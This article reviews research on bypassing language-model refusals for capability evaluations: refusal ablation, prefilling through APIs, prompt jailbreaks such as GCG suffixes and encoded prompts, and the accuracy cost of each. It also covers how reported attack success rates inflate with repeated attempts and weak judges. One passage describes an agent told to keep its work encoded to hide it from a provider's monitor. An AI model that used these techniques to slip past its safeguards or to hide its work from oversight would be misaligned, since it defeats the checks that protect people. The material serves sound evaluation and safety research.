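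AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar approach to two earlier open-weight models. One of them occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times and didn't need prefilling or ablation. It didn't otherwise tailor its methods to maximise the models' performance, and thinks its results probably underestimate their maximum capability slightly.

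## What else changes in a model when its refusals are bypassed?

An evaluator who bypasses a model's refusals wants everything else about it to stay the same. Otherwise, a wrong answer could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that the intervention damaged the model. Early tests found that ablation did little damage. In later tests, losses ranged from none to more than a quarter of a model's score on a hard test, and one of them found changes in behaviour that an accuracy test would miss. Prefilling can also greatly reduce accuracy if it makes the model skip its reasoning.

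### The 2024 tests

Arditi and colleagues tested their 13 chat models before and after the weight edit on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (multi-step school maths problems). For the largest model in each family, every score stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. Most smaller models' scores also changed little, but one model with seven billion parameters fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K.

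The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The researchers attribute this to its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which come close to the topics that models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original model rejected the premise. The ablated version conceded that there was no definitive proof, then suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. Correcting a user may therefore depend partly on the same direction as refusing.

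The researchers ran these benchmarks without the chat template, as a public leaderboard did at the time, so the scores don't quite reflect how the models perform in normal use. None of the 13 models was a reasoning model.

### How much depends on the edit

"Ablation" covers many edits that differ in which layers they change and how strongly. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) measured the effects of three implementations on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. One model scored 70.9% on GSM8K before editing and 72.4%, 70.5% or 52.1% afterward, depending on the implementation. The implementation that produced the 52.1% score lowered another model's score by only 0.15 points, so the damage depended on the combination of model and edit.

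The standard error on GSM8K was about 1.3 points, so the small gain could be chance, but the large loss can't be sampling noise in the test. But Young made each edit only once, and a second attempt might have given different results.

MMLU scores never changed by more than 1.6 points. Young suggests that maths and refusal may share some of the model's internal mechanisms. He also mentions a simpler possibility, that small errors build up over several steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would solve 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of eight-step problems. If an edit lowered the rate per step to 95%, the model would solve 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of them, but its score on one-step questions would fall by only three points.

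People who make abliterated models often cite a low KL divergence between the original and edited models' first-token predictions on harmless requests as evidence that the edit did little damage. This measure is quick to calculate, but it can't detect errors that appear later in an answer.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested a public abliterated version of a 12-billion-parameter model. The abliterated version had a divergence of only 0.10, but it scored 12.3% lower than the original on average across seven general benchmarks, and 27.8% lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. These are relative losses, so a GPQA Diamond score of 40% would fall to about 29%.

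*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* also found that a low first-token divergence didn't guarantee a small loss. One variant of the edit, adjusted for the way some models rescale each layer's output, lowered two models' average scores across five benchmarks by 21.4 and 8.1 points. But removing refusals doesn't have to cause a large loss. The study also tested eight abliterated models published by other people, and four of them refused less than the study's own best versions of the same models while keeping average scores within a point of the originals.

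### Pushing the same edit further

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for the military. Their 20-billion-parameter model refused nearly all of 221 questions that US Army veterans had written as examples of legitimate requests. The researchers made progressively stronger edits to the model and tested it after each one. The table shows the share of the veterans' questions it answered and the relative change in its other scores.

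| Questions answered | Military tests (average) | General tests (average) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (original) | – | – | – | – |
| 29.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% | −6.9% | +1.1% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% | +0.3% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% | +0.8% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% | −1.7% |

Removing most of the refusals did little damage to the model, but removing the last ones did a lot. The model also answered fewer questions after the strongest edit than after a weaker one.

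In one model, none of the changes in GSM8K score was statistically significant, so an evaluator who used only that benchmark would have concluded that even the strongest edit was harmless. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K score fell by 18.2%. Evaluators can therefore miss damage in one model when they use a benchmark that reveals it in another.

The researchers read some of a heavily edited version's wrong answers to questions that the original model had answered correctly. The edited version's reasoning was as long as the original's but contained more mistakes, and the researchers found no clear pattern in them.

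Reasoning models may generally be more easily damaged by ablation. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated the refusal direction in four reasoning models and typically found relative losses of 5% to 30% on harmless reasoning benchmarks. Ablation also removed refusals less reliably than it had in the chat models of 2024. The researchers conclude that a single direction doesn't separate refusal from general ability as cleanly in reasoning models.

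The same study found that the reasoning these models write partly determines whether they refuse. When the researchers generated several answers to the same request, the outcomes varied much less if all the answers followed the same written reasoning. Ablation has to act throughout that reasoning, so small errors may have more chance to accumulate.

### A task with nothing to refuse

Accuracy tests can't show whether an edited model has become bolder, more agreeable or less careful. Arditi and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that ablation didn't seem to change a model's personality, but they didn't study this in depth.

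In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) used a stock market decision to test what else changes when a model's refusals are removed. Each model played the research director of a fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate about a company, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. It also had to state its confidence, choose a time horizon and write one sentence criticizing its own decision.

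Fafuła asked four models for weekly decisions on 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, repeating each request five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The models were a Gemma model, a Qwen model and an abliterated version of each, with both abliterated versions from the same publisher. Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect their inclinations more than their skill.

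The original models never refused the task. Any change after abliteration was therefore a side effect, since there were no refusals to remove.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt, per 100 words | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Words such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
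| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Choice of a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

Both abliterated models were more optimistic, wrote longer self-criticisms and expressed less explicit doubt. Their stated confidence moved in opposite directions, though the change in Gemma's average was tiny. The choice of time horizon changed much in Qwen but not in Gemma, which had chosen one week almost every time before abliteration.

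The Polish market's rise during the period can't explain the difference in optimism, because both versions of each model received the same information. The abliterated versions were also more optimistic in the weeks when the market fell.

Fafuła argues that if abliteration simply made a model less inhibited, confidence should have risen in both, instead of shifting in opposite directions. Confidence was also a poor guide to behaviour. After abliteration, Gemma reported confidence of 0.60 or below in 30% of its decisions, up from 16%, but it was no more likely to change its prediction when asked again.

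General damage to the models doesn't seem to explain the shifts either. All four models followed the required format every time, and Qwen did equally well on every instruction-following check before and after abliteration. Gemma was slightly worse at one part of the task after abliteration. The share of cases in which it named a specific price or level that would change its answer fell from 95% to 85%.

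The result for optimism is the strongest, because Fafuła had registered that prediction before collecting the data. He drew up the list of doubt words after the run, and chose the 0.60 threshold after the one he had registered captured almost no decisions. He treats the results from both as exploratory.

This single-author draft covers two model families, one task, one language and the edits of one publisher, which hasn't fully disclosed its procedure. The study also didn't test models with a random direction removed, so it can't show whether the shifts come from losing the refusal direction or from any edit to the weights. It is good evidence that an abliterated model can behave differently on a task unrelated to refusal, but weak evidence that other abliterated models will become more optimistic.

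Fafuła also got two false results. In a pilot study, he compared compressed versions of an original model and its abliterated counterpart, but each had been compressed with different software. Abliteration appeared to make the model state low confidence less often, while the uncompressed Gemma models showed the reverse. Later, he found that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, so he discarded those results and collected new ones with the correct template. An evaluator who downloads an abliterated model could easily mistake the results of either problem for effects of abliteration.

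### What prefilling does to accuracy

Struppek and colleagues tested whether prefilling lowers scores on GPQA Diamond and on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. They wrote response openings for these harmless questions in the same 23 styles they had used for harmful requests, then compared the scores with those from runs without prefilling.

Researchers made gpt-oss-120b skip its reasoning stage and supplied the start of its final answer. Its ordinary score on MATH-500 was 96.2%, and almost every style of opening lowered it by 10 to 54 points. The three styles most effective at getting harmful answers across models lowered it by 17.4, 33.9 and 37.7 points. On GPQA Diamond, its score fell by an average of 14.8 points from 70.3%.

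In this comparison, the prefilled model both skipped its reasoning stage and had to continue someone else's opening. The missing reasoning seems to account for much of the loss, because an opening tailored to the model that didn't skip its reasoning lowered scores by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. But the wording must matter too, since the losses varied widely among openings that all skipped the reasoning.

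The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing on MATH-500 under most styles of opening, and a few slightly improved their scores. The losses came mainly from openings that disrupted the text, for example by reversing words or breaking them up with punctuation. On GPQA Diamond, both models mostly kept their accuracy, with some declines.

Struppek and colleagues point out that skipping the reasoning stage may not matter much for harmful requests that call only for factual knowledge. But it matters a great deal when an evaluator wants to know whether a model could plan an experiment or find an error in a protocol, because a low score might only show how badly the model does when it can't reason first. Prompt-based jailbreaks can also reduce accuracy.

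### Prefilled and ablated answers compared

The same researchers compared the quality of harmful answers from prefilled models with those from abliterated versions. For each request, they took the answer from each group that their judges had rated most helpful, favouring longer ones. GPT-5.2 then chose between the two on clarity, completeness and depth. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, in case GPT-5.2 favoured whichever answer came first.

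| Model | Prefilled answer preferred | Ablated answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 7.8% | 92.2% |

For Qwen3-Next Thinking, openings tailored to the model raised the preference for prefilled answers to 28.5%.

These results are almost the reverse of the maths results. Prefilling badly damaged gpt-oss-120b's accuracy, yet the judge preferred its prefilled answers. The Qwen3-Next models kept their accuracy when prefilled but gave less detailed answers than their ablated versions. The judge didn't check whether answers were correct, so it could have rated wrong answers highly if they were clear and thorough.

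The researchers call the comparison preliminary. For each request, they had up to 115 prefilled answers to choose from but only five from the abliterated model, which gave prefilling an advantage. That makes the preference for the ablated Qwen3-Next answers more convincing and the gpt-oss-120b result less so. The researchers also used only one abliterated version of each model, and a different edit might have produced better or worse answers.

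### What to check on harmless tasks

The most useful check is to give the original and modified models the same harmless questions, as close as possible to the dangerous ones in subject, difficulty and format. General benchmarks are a poor substitute because the loss can vary by subject. At one edit strength, FitzGerald and colleagues found almost no change on a test for combat medics but a 16.2% relative loss on one about the C-130 aircraft.

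In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model answered 60 and got 45 right. Once the evaluator had removed its refusals, it got 16 of the other 40 right. Suppose the evaluator asks the first 60 again and the edited model gets only 39 right, a drop of 6 from 45, or 13%. If the edit reduced correct answers on the refused questions by the same proportion, the original model would have got about 16 × 45/39 ≈ 18 of them right had it answered them.

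This is only a rough correction, because the refused questions may be harder and the edit may do more damage to the model's answers to them. The total can also hide larger changes. If the edited model lost ten correct answers and gained four, the total would show a loss of only six, so the evaluator should compare the answers question by question. Repeating the test, and the edit where possible, shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

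When testing with prefilling, the evaluator should begin the answers to harmless questions with the same kind of prefix as the answers to harmful ones. Testing without a prefix would not show how much prefilling worsens the model's answers, because prefilling doesn't change the weights. The evaluator should also check that the model still reasons before it answers, and compare the exact tokens that each version receives. Fafuła found the faulty template by comparing these tokens.

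At least some of the questions should require several steps and a written answer. If the evaluation involves judgement or long tasks, it should also include harmless decisions that the original model never refuses, so testers can check whether the modified version makes different choices.

If ablation and prefilling give different scores on the dangerous questions, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the evaluator should use the higher score instead of averaging them, because both are lower bounds on what the model can do.

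## How do these techniques differ from jailbreaks that work through prompts alone?

A black-box jailbreak changes the prompt, prefilling supplies the start of the answer, and refusal ablation changes the computation inside the model. These differences determine who can use each technique, how long its effect lasts and whether anyone else can stop it. The techniques differ much less in answer quality on newer models than on older ones, where prompt jailbreaks appeared to produce clearly worse answers.

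| | Black-box jailbreak | Prefilling | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The user's messages, sometimes also the system instructions | The start of the assistant's turn | The weights, or the activations during a run |
| What it alters | The prompt or conversation | The first tokens of the answer | The activations or the weights |
| Work for each request | None for a reusable prompt, a new search for others | Usually a short new opening | None after the edit |
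| How long the effect lasts | While the prompt stays in the conversation | For the answer it begins | Permanently, in an abliterated copy |
| Can a provider detect or patch it? | Yes on a hosted service, no on a downloaded copy | Yes on a hosted service, no on a downloaded copy | No |
| Usual cost in answer quality | From almost nothing to about 90% of accuracy | Often small if the model still reasons first, large if it doesn't | Often small, but over a quarter on some hard tests |

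The figures in the last row come from different models and tests, so they don't rank the techniques.

Ablation requires the most access, but afterwards the user can ask questions without special wording. With prefilling, openings that mentioned the subject of the request generally worked better than generic ones in tests by Struppek and colleagues. Most openings therefore need adapting to the request, though software can do this automatically.

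Struppek and colleagues note that prompt jailbreaks are often the easiest to use once someone has found them, but that they can stop working when a developer releases a new version. In *Security Stress Test*, however, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried a prompt shared on social media for an earlier model, and it worked unchanged on that model's successor. The successor had refused every high-risk request in the test when asked directly, but the prompt worked for all of them.

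The same test compared three levels of access, all through the developer's hosted service, and showed that more access doesn't always mean less work. Reusing the public prompt took about 15 minutes. Writing a new attack that also used the system message took about 45 minutes, and writing one that used a prefill took about 150. All three succeeded on more than 99% of the requests, so the test couldn't show whether extra access makes attacks more successful. The 15 minutes also don't include the time someone else spent discovering the public prompt.

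On a downloaded copy, which the developer can't update, a prompt that works today will go on working.

### Why prefilling sits between the categories

Prefilling requires control of the assistant's turn but not of the weights. An ordinary chat window doesn't give users this control, and a hosted service gives it to customers only if its API supports prefilling.

Some APIs let users write the start of the model's answer. DeepSeek's API reference, *Chat Completions API*, describes a beta feature that forces the answer to begin with the user's text and can also accept text for the model's reasoning stage. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes a similar option.

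Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to recommend prefilling for skipping introductions, enforcing formats such as JSON and keeping a model in character during role play. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from the Claude 4.6 generation onward return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer. The guide says these models follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefilling are no longer needed. One of the old uses it lists is getting around unnecessary refusals. Earlier models still accept prefills, and developers can still insert assistant messages elsewhere in a conversation.

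A company that hosts a model can switch prefilling off for its customers, much as it can block a known jailbreak prompt. If it leaves prefilling on, it can still screen the prefilled text along with the request. Once someone has downloaded the weights, prefilling is as hard to prevent as ablation.

If an evaluator prefills a model through a hosted service, the result reflects both the model and any filters the provider runs, while a test on a downloaded copy without filters reflects the model alone. An evaluator who wants to know what someone could do with published weights needs the second result, because a prefill that fails on the hosted service could have been stopped by the filters alone.

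### An early comparison

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared abliteration with prompt jailbreaks on 159 requests from HarmBench, using HarmBench's classifier to identify harmful answers. Under HarmBench's rules, each model runs with its default system prompt, the general instructions placed before the conversation. The researchers also tested their abliterated models without this prompt, because someone who has the weights can leave it out.

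| Abliterated model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |

Removing the system prompt raised the number of successful attacks on the Llama model from 36 to 127. For the Qwen model, it lowered the number by seven, which could easily be chance.

The Llama and Qwen models seem to differ in how strongly they respond to system instructions in general. The Llama prompt contains explicit safety instructions, while the Qwen prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when the researchers gave the Llama prompt to the abliterated Qwen model, its rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 different system prompts, the Llama model's rate averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and the Qwen model's averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. An abliterated model may therefore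 still decline harmful requests if its system prompt instructs it to, and an evaluator who leaves those instructions in place may underestimate what the model would do without them.

With the default system prompts, abliteration did about as well as the better prompt attacks. The strongest of those was usually GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for a string of text to add to a request. When researchers ran a separate GCG search for every request, the attack succeeded on 34.5% of requests with the Llama model and 79.5% with the Qwen model. Abliteration succeeded on 22.6% and 79.2%, using a single edit to each model for all requests.

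The Llama model's 79.9% without a system prompt can't be fairly compared with GCG's 34.5%, which was measured with one. The comparison has no GCG result without the system prompt, and removing it might have raised GCG's score too.

GCG is only partly a black-box jailbreak. Its search uses gradients, which can't be computed without a model's weights, but the string it produces is ordinary text that anyone could send to a hosted model without access to that model's weights. One version of GCG searches across several open models at once, in the hope that the string will also work on others. Arditi and colleagues caution that it's unclear how well strings developed on open models transfer to hosted ones.

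### Does a prompt jailbreak suppress the same signal?

A prompt jailbreak and refusal ablation may affect the same part of the model, even if they look unrelated. Arditi and colleagues looked for evidence of this in a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, using an adversarial suffix, a string added to the end of a request to prevent a refusal.

The researchers ran the model on 128 harmful requests in three forms: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix was a control, since adding any text might affect the model. For each run, they measured how closely the activation at the last token of the prompt aligned with the refusal direction. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

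The alignment was high for the unchanged harmful requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless requests, which means the suffix had weakened the signal that ablation removes.

The researchers also examined the eight attention heads that added most to the refusal direction. Normally, these heads attended mainly to the tokens of the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was present, much of their attention shifted to the suffix, and they added far less to the refusal direction. A random suffix didn't have this effect. In this model, the suffix appears to have worked partly by drawing attention away from the content that would have triggered a refusal.

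This suggests that the three techniques counter refusal in different ways. The adversarial suffix prevents much of the refusal signal from forming, while ablation erases the signal from the residual stream. Prefilling leaves the activations at the request unchanged but adds the opening of an answer, which outweighs their effect on the rest of the answer.

However, the evidence for the suffix's part in this account is thin. The researchers acknowledge that they analyzed only one suffix on one model, which was the smallest of the 13 in their paper. The suffix was also unusually effective. They generated 100 and found one that worked across a wide range of requests. Other suffixes might work differently, as might jailbreaks written in ordinary language, and *HARC* found that some jailbreak prompts suppress the harmfulness direction instead. The researchers also observed the signal falling but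 didn't test whether restoring it would bring the refusals back, so they can't say how much of the suffix's success depended on it.

### The jailbreak tax

Arditi and colleagues saw it as an advantage of their method, abliteration, that it had little effect on a model's performance, whereas jailbreak prompts may reduce performance considerably. Researchers had already found that some jailbreaks lowered scores on academic questions, but the loss on harmful requests was hard to measure because few people can tell whether a dangerous answer is correct. Evaluators also rarely have a version of the model without safety training for comparison.

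In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They either told a model in its system prompt not to answer questions about biology or maths, or fine-tuned it to refuse them. They also reworded school maths problems to mention harmful things, which triggered a model's existing safety training without changing the arithmetic. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers.

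They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answers, so a jailbreak that often fails doesn't have a higher tax for that reason alone.

The tax varied widely. A model with 70 billion parameters normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. One method, which has a second model rewrite the prompt, reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, which would leave about 8.5% of the problems solved. The largest loss across all the experiments was 92%. Fine-tuning the refusals away reduced accuracy only slightly, as did one of the prompt-only methods. So in 2025, whether an attack was white-box or black-box didn't determine the size of the tax.

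A jailbreak's success rate was also a poor predictor of its tax. Some methods bypassed refusals about equally often but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. On the reworded maths problems, two methods got a commercial model to answer more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

In one example, a model had to compare two workers' earnings, paid in kilograms of cargo, after 20 shipments. It correctly gave a difference of 20 kilograms in the harmless version. After a jailbreak got it to answer the version about smuggling, it explained its working in detail but divided the shipments between two pay rates for no reason and arrived at 7 kilograms. A judge that looked only for a willing and thorough answer would have counted this as a successful jailbreak.

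The biology and maths taxes aren't directly comparable, because guessing alone would still score about 25% on the four-option biology questions. From a starting accuracy of 79.2%, that would be a tax of only (79.2 − 25)/79.2 ≈ 68%. One method also got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one set-up. If those questions were easier than the rest, the method's true tax was higher than the estimate.

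Nikolić and colleagues also compared versions of the same model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For most attacks, the jailbreak tax was about as high in the larger models as in the smallest. Harder maths problems did not consistently lead to a higher tax either.

### Newer models lose less

A year later, Anthropic researchers reached a different conclusion about capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been trying to defeat Anthropic's safeguards. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the text with some form of encoding.

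The researchers used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the model to work through a question and kept the best score, since an attacker would also look for the best approach. No single approach was best more than about a fifth of the time, so testing only one would have made the jailbreaks seem to lower the model's scores more than they need to.

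The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak, followed by the average across all the jailbreaks. Opus 4.6 was using its maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
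| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from CloningScenarios, and its average loss on the other four tests was about 3.5%.

Jailbroken and at maximum effort, Opus 4.6 also outperformed a non-jailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. This may matter more for assessing risk than the percentage lost, because a strong model can lose some accuracy and still be more useful than a weaker model at its best.

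Zhu and colleagues think much of the improvement comes from the stronger models' ability to decode disguised text. In transcripts from three models, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers, and the strongest model could decode some text that the weakest could not. Jailbreaks without encoding reduced performance much less from Sonnet 4 onward, typically by under 10%.

This may also explain why the two studies disagree. Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of one generation of models, while Zhu and colleagues compared models from several generations, one of which also used extended reasoning. The attacks also differed. All 28 attacks in the later study applied a fixed transformation to the question, so a capable enough model could recover the original. The most damaging attacks in the earlier study had another model rewrite the prompt, and if rewriting loses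 or distorts part of the question, even a more capable model can't fully restore it. Nobody has yet run the same attacks on both groups of models, so it isn't clear that the jailbreak tax has fallen for rewriting attacks.

The later study is also limited because it covers one company's models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. It measured the loss separately from whether a jailbreak worked, and most of the 28 jailbreaks couldn't get past the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen requests and answers.

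On the three models that those classifiers protect, one automated attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the latest classifier, while reducing accuracy on the harmless tests by less than 5%. The range from 92% to 100% is a difference of only two requests. An attack that was better at evading the classifier didn't reduce the model's accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it's safe to deploy.

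Ablation's advantage over prompt jailbreaks is also less clear because Yamaguchi and colleagues found larger performance losses in reasoning models than the 2024 tests had found in chat models. Their models and tests differ from those in the Claude study, so the results don't show that ablation now reduces performance more than a good prompt jailbreak does. But an evaluator can no longer assume that it reduces performance less.

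### Where the loss remains

Jailbreaks still seem to reduce accuracy more on tasks that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test required by comparing the models' scores when they answered immediately with their best scores when they reasoned first. The gap was about 1 point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. The pattern was strong in the more capable models, but it is based on only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

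Longer jailbreaks also did more damage. The number of tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt predicted the loss fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match), whether or not the attack used encoding. On CloningScenarios, which has long questions, the median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens.

The largest losses came from a preliminary test of agents, in which a model did open-ended biology research using tools and delegating work to other copies of itself. The researchers used a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help with any request, so refusals weren't a factor. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score across nine jailbreaks. One jailbreak lowered the score by only 1.7%, and another lowered it by 75.6%. The researchers had to adapt attacks designed for single questions, and better adaptations might preserve more of the model's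 ability.

Part of this loss comes from having to hide the work from the provider's monitor. When the researchers first gave the agent an encoded task, it decoded the instructions once and did the rest in plain text, which a monitor could have read and blocked. They therefore instructed it to keep its notes and messages encoded throughout, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns on average, depending on the encoding. Someone running an abliterated model on their own computer has no provider's monitor to hide from, so the agent can do all of its work in plain text.

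## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether prefilling works. Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that it raised the attack success rate on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model only from 13% to 20%. Struppek and colleagues reported rates close to 100% for most recent models. They tested 50 models, including the same Llama model, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

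### The same model in both studies

| Requests and measure | Attempts per request | Without prefilling | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, one fixed opening | 1 | 13% | 20% |
| ClearHarm, best strategy | 5 | 67.0% | 93.3% |
| ClearHarm, any success | 115 | 93.3% | 98.3% |

The first row comes from Kuo and colleagues and the other two from Struppek and colleagues. Even without prefilling, the reported rates are far apart, at 13% in one study and 93.3% in the other. Most of this gap must therefore come from how the researchers posed their requests and counted the results, and the most obvious difference is the number of attempts.

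The wording of the opening also affects the success rate. Kuo and colleagues used a generic opening that agreed to help without mentioning the subject of the request. Struppek and colleagues also had little success with generic openings, which averaged 19.6% across six large recent models, even with five variants per request. Openings that agreed and named the subject averaged 47.1%, and the three most effective strategies averaged 67% to 74%. The 19.6% is close to Kuo and colleagues' 20% partly by chance, because the models, requests and number of attempts differed. But both results suggest that a generic opening is a weak test of prefilling.

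The two studies also used different requests and judges. On a second set of 313 requests, Struppek and colleagues' any-success rates for the Llama model were 80.5% without prefilling and 92.7% with it, so changing the requests made some difference, but far less than 80 points. They also counted an answer only if two judges agreed, which can lower a rate but not raise it compared with using either judge alone. Neither study used the other's requests or judges, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each difference contributed.

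For this Llama model, the rate near 100% comes mostly from repeated attempts. By contrast, Qwen3-Next Instruct's rate rose from 7.3% without prefilling to 97.2% with it, even though both conditions used 115 attempts.

### A small chance, many times

The earlier calculation for 115 runs without a prefix follows from a general formula. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

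1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 2%, 115 attempts give 1 − 0.98¹¹⁵ ≈ 90%.

By the same formula, the Llama model's 13% becomes 50% after five attempts, and its 20% becomes 67%. Struppek and colleagues reported 67% and 93% for five attempts. Repetition could therefore explain much of the gap, and better openings, different requests and different judges could explain the rest.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, because models answer some requests much more readily than others. Suppose a model complies with a tenth of requests 20% of the time and never complies with the rest. Its average rate is still 2% per attempt, but after 115 attempts at each request it will have complied with about 10% of them, instead of the 90% expected if attempts were independent.

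Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. The average success rate on one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual requests became much more varied. Two tests with the same average success rate on one attempt can therefore have different success rates after a hundred attempts.

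Repeating a harmful request can get past a model's refusals without any jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to an early chat model exactly as written. In the ordinary test, none of them succeeded. When the researchers asked for 100 answers to each request at the software's default temperature, half of the requests succeeded at least once, according to a judge model that graded answers against written criteria. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a 0.7% chance per attempt would produce that result. A single pass through the 50 requests would then make the model look perfectly safe about 70% of the time, because no request would succeed.

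Repeated attempts also magnify a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful one will still score 1 − 0.99¹¹⁵ ≈ 69% with 115 attempts per request. This doesn't seem to have happened with plain refusals in the large prefilling study, where one model produced 20,585 answers without prefilling and the two judges agreed on a harmful answer for only one of the 179 requests. The judges may make more mistakes on answers that begin agreeably and then offer nothing useful.

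### Ninety-six edits against one opening

Repeated attempts can inflate ablation results in the same way. Kuo and colleagues made 96 different edits to the model and counted a request as a success if any of the 96 edited versions gave a harmful answer. They also measured how the rate depended on the number of edits. These are the results on BeaverTails for a version of the Llama model with extra training meant to protect its safeguards:

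| Edits tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 4% | 16% | 26% | 39% | 73% |
| Chosen by testing on other requests | 58% | 69% | 70% | 72% | 73% |

If attempts were independent and all requests equally difficult, a 4% chance of success per edit would give a 98% success rate after 96 edits. The actual rate was 73%, so here too repetition helped less than the formula predicts.

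The second row is closer to what someone would get by downloading an abliterated model that someone else had already tuned. One well-chosen edit achieved most of what the full search did, so in this case the 73% isn't very misleading.

The paper concludes that abliteration is much more effective than prefilling, but its main comparison allows abliteration 96 attempts and prefilling one. With one attempt each, the conclusion still holds for this model, where abliteration succeeded on 58% of requests and prefilling on 6%. It does not hold for a second defended version, where the chosen abliteration edit succeeded on 6% of requests and prefilling on 9%.

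### What counts as a success

The cheapest judge is a list of refusal phrases, and an answer that contains none of them counts as a success. Another is a classifier, which is a model trained on labelled answers. A third is a general-purpose model that grades answers against a written rubric. Researchers usually check these three against human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three of these on eight kinds of jailbreak, using three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows the average success rates for three of the jailbreaks and for all eight.

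| Jailbreak | Word list | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

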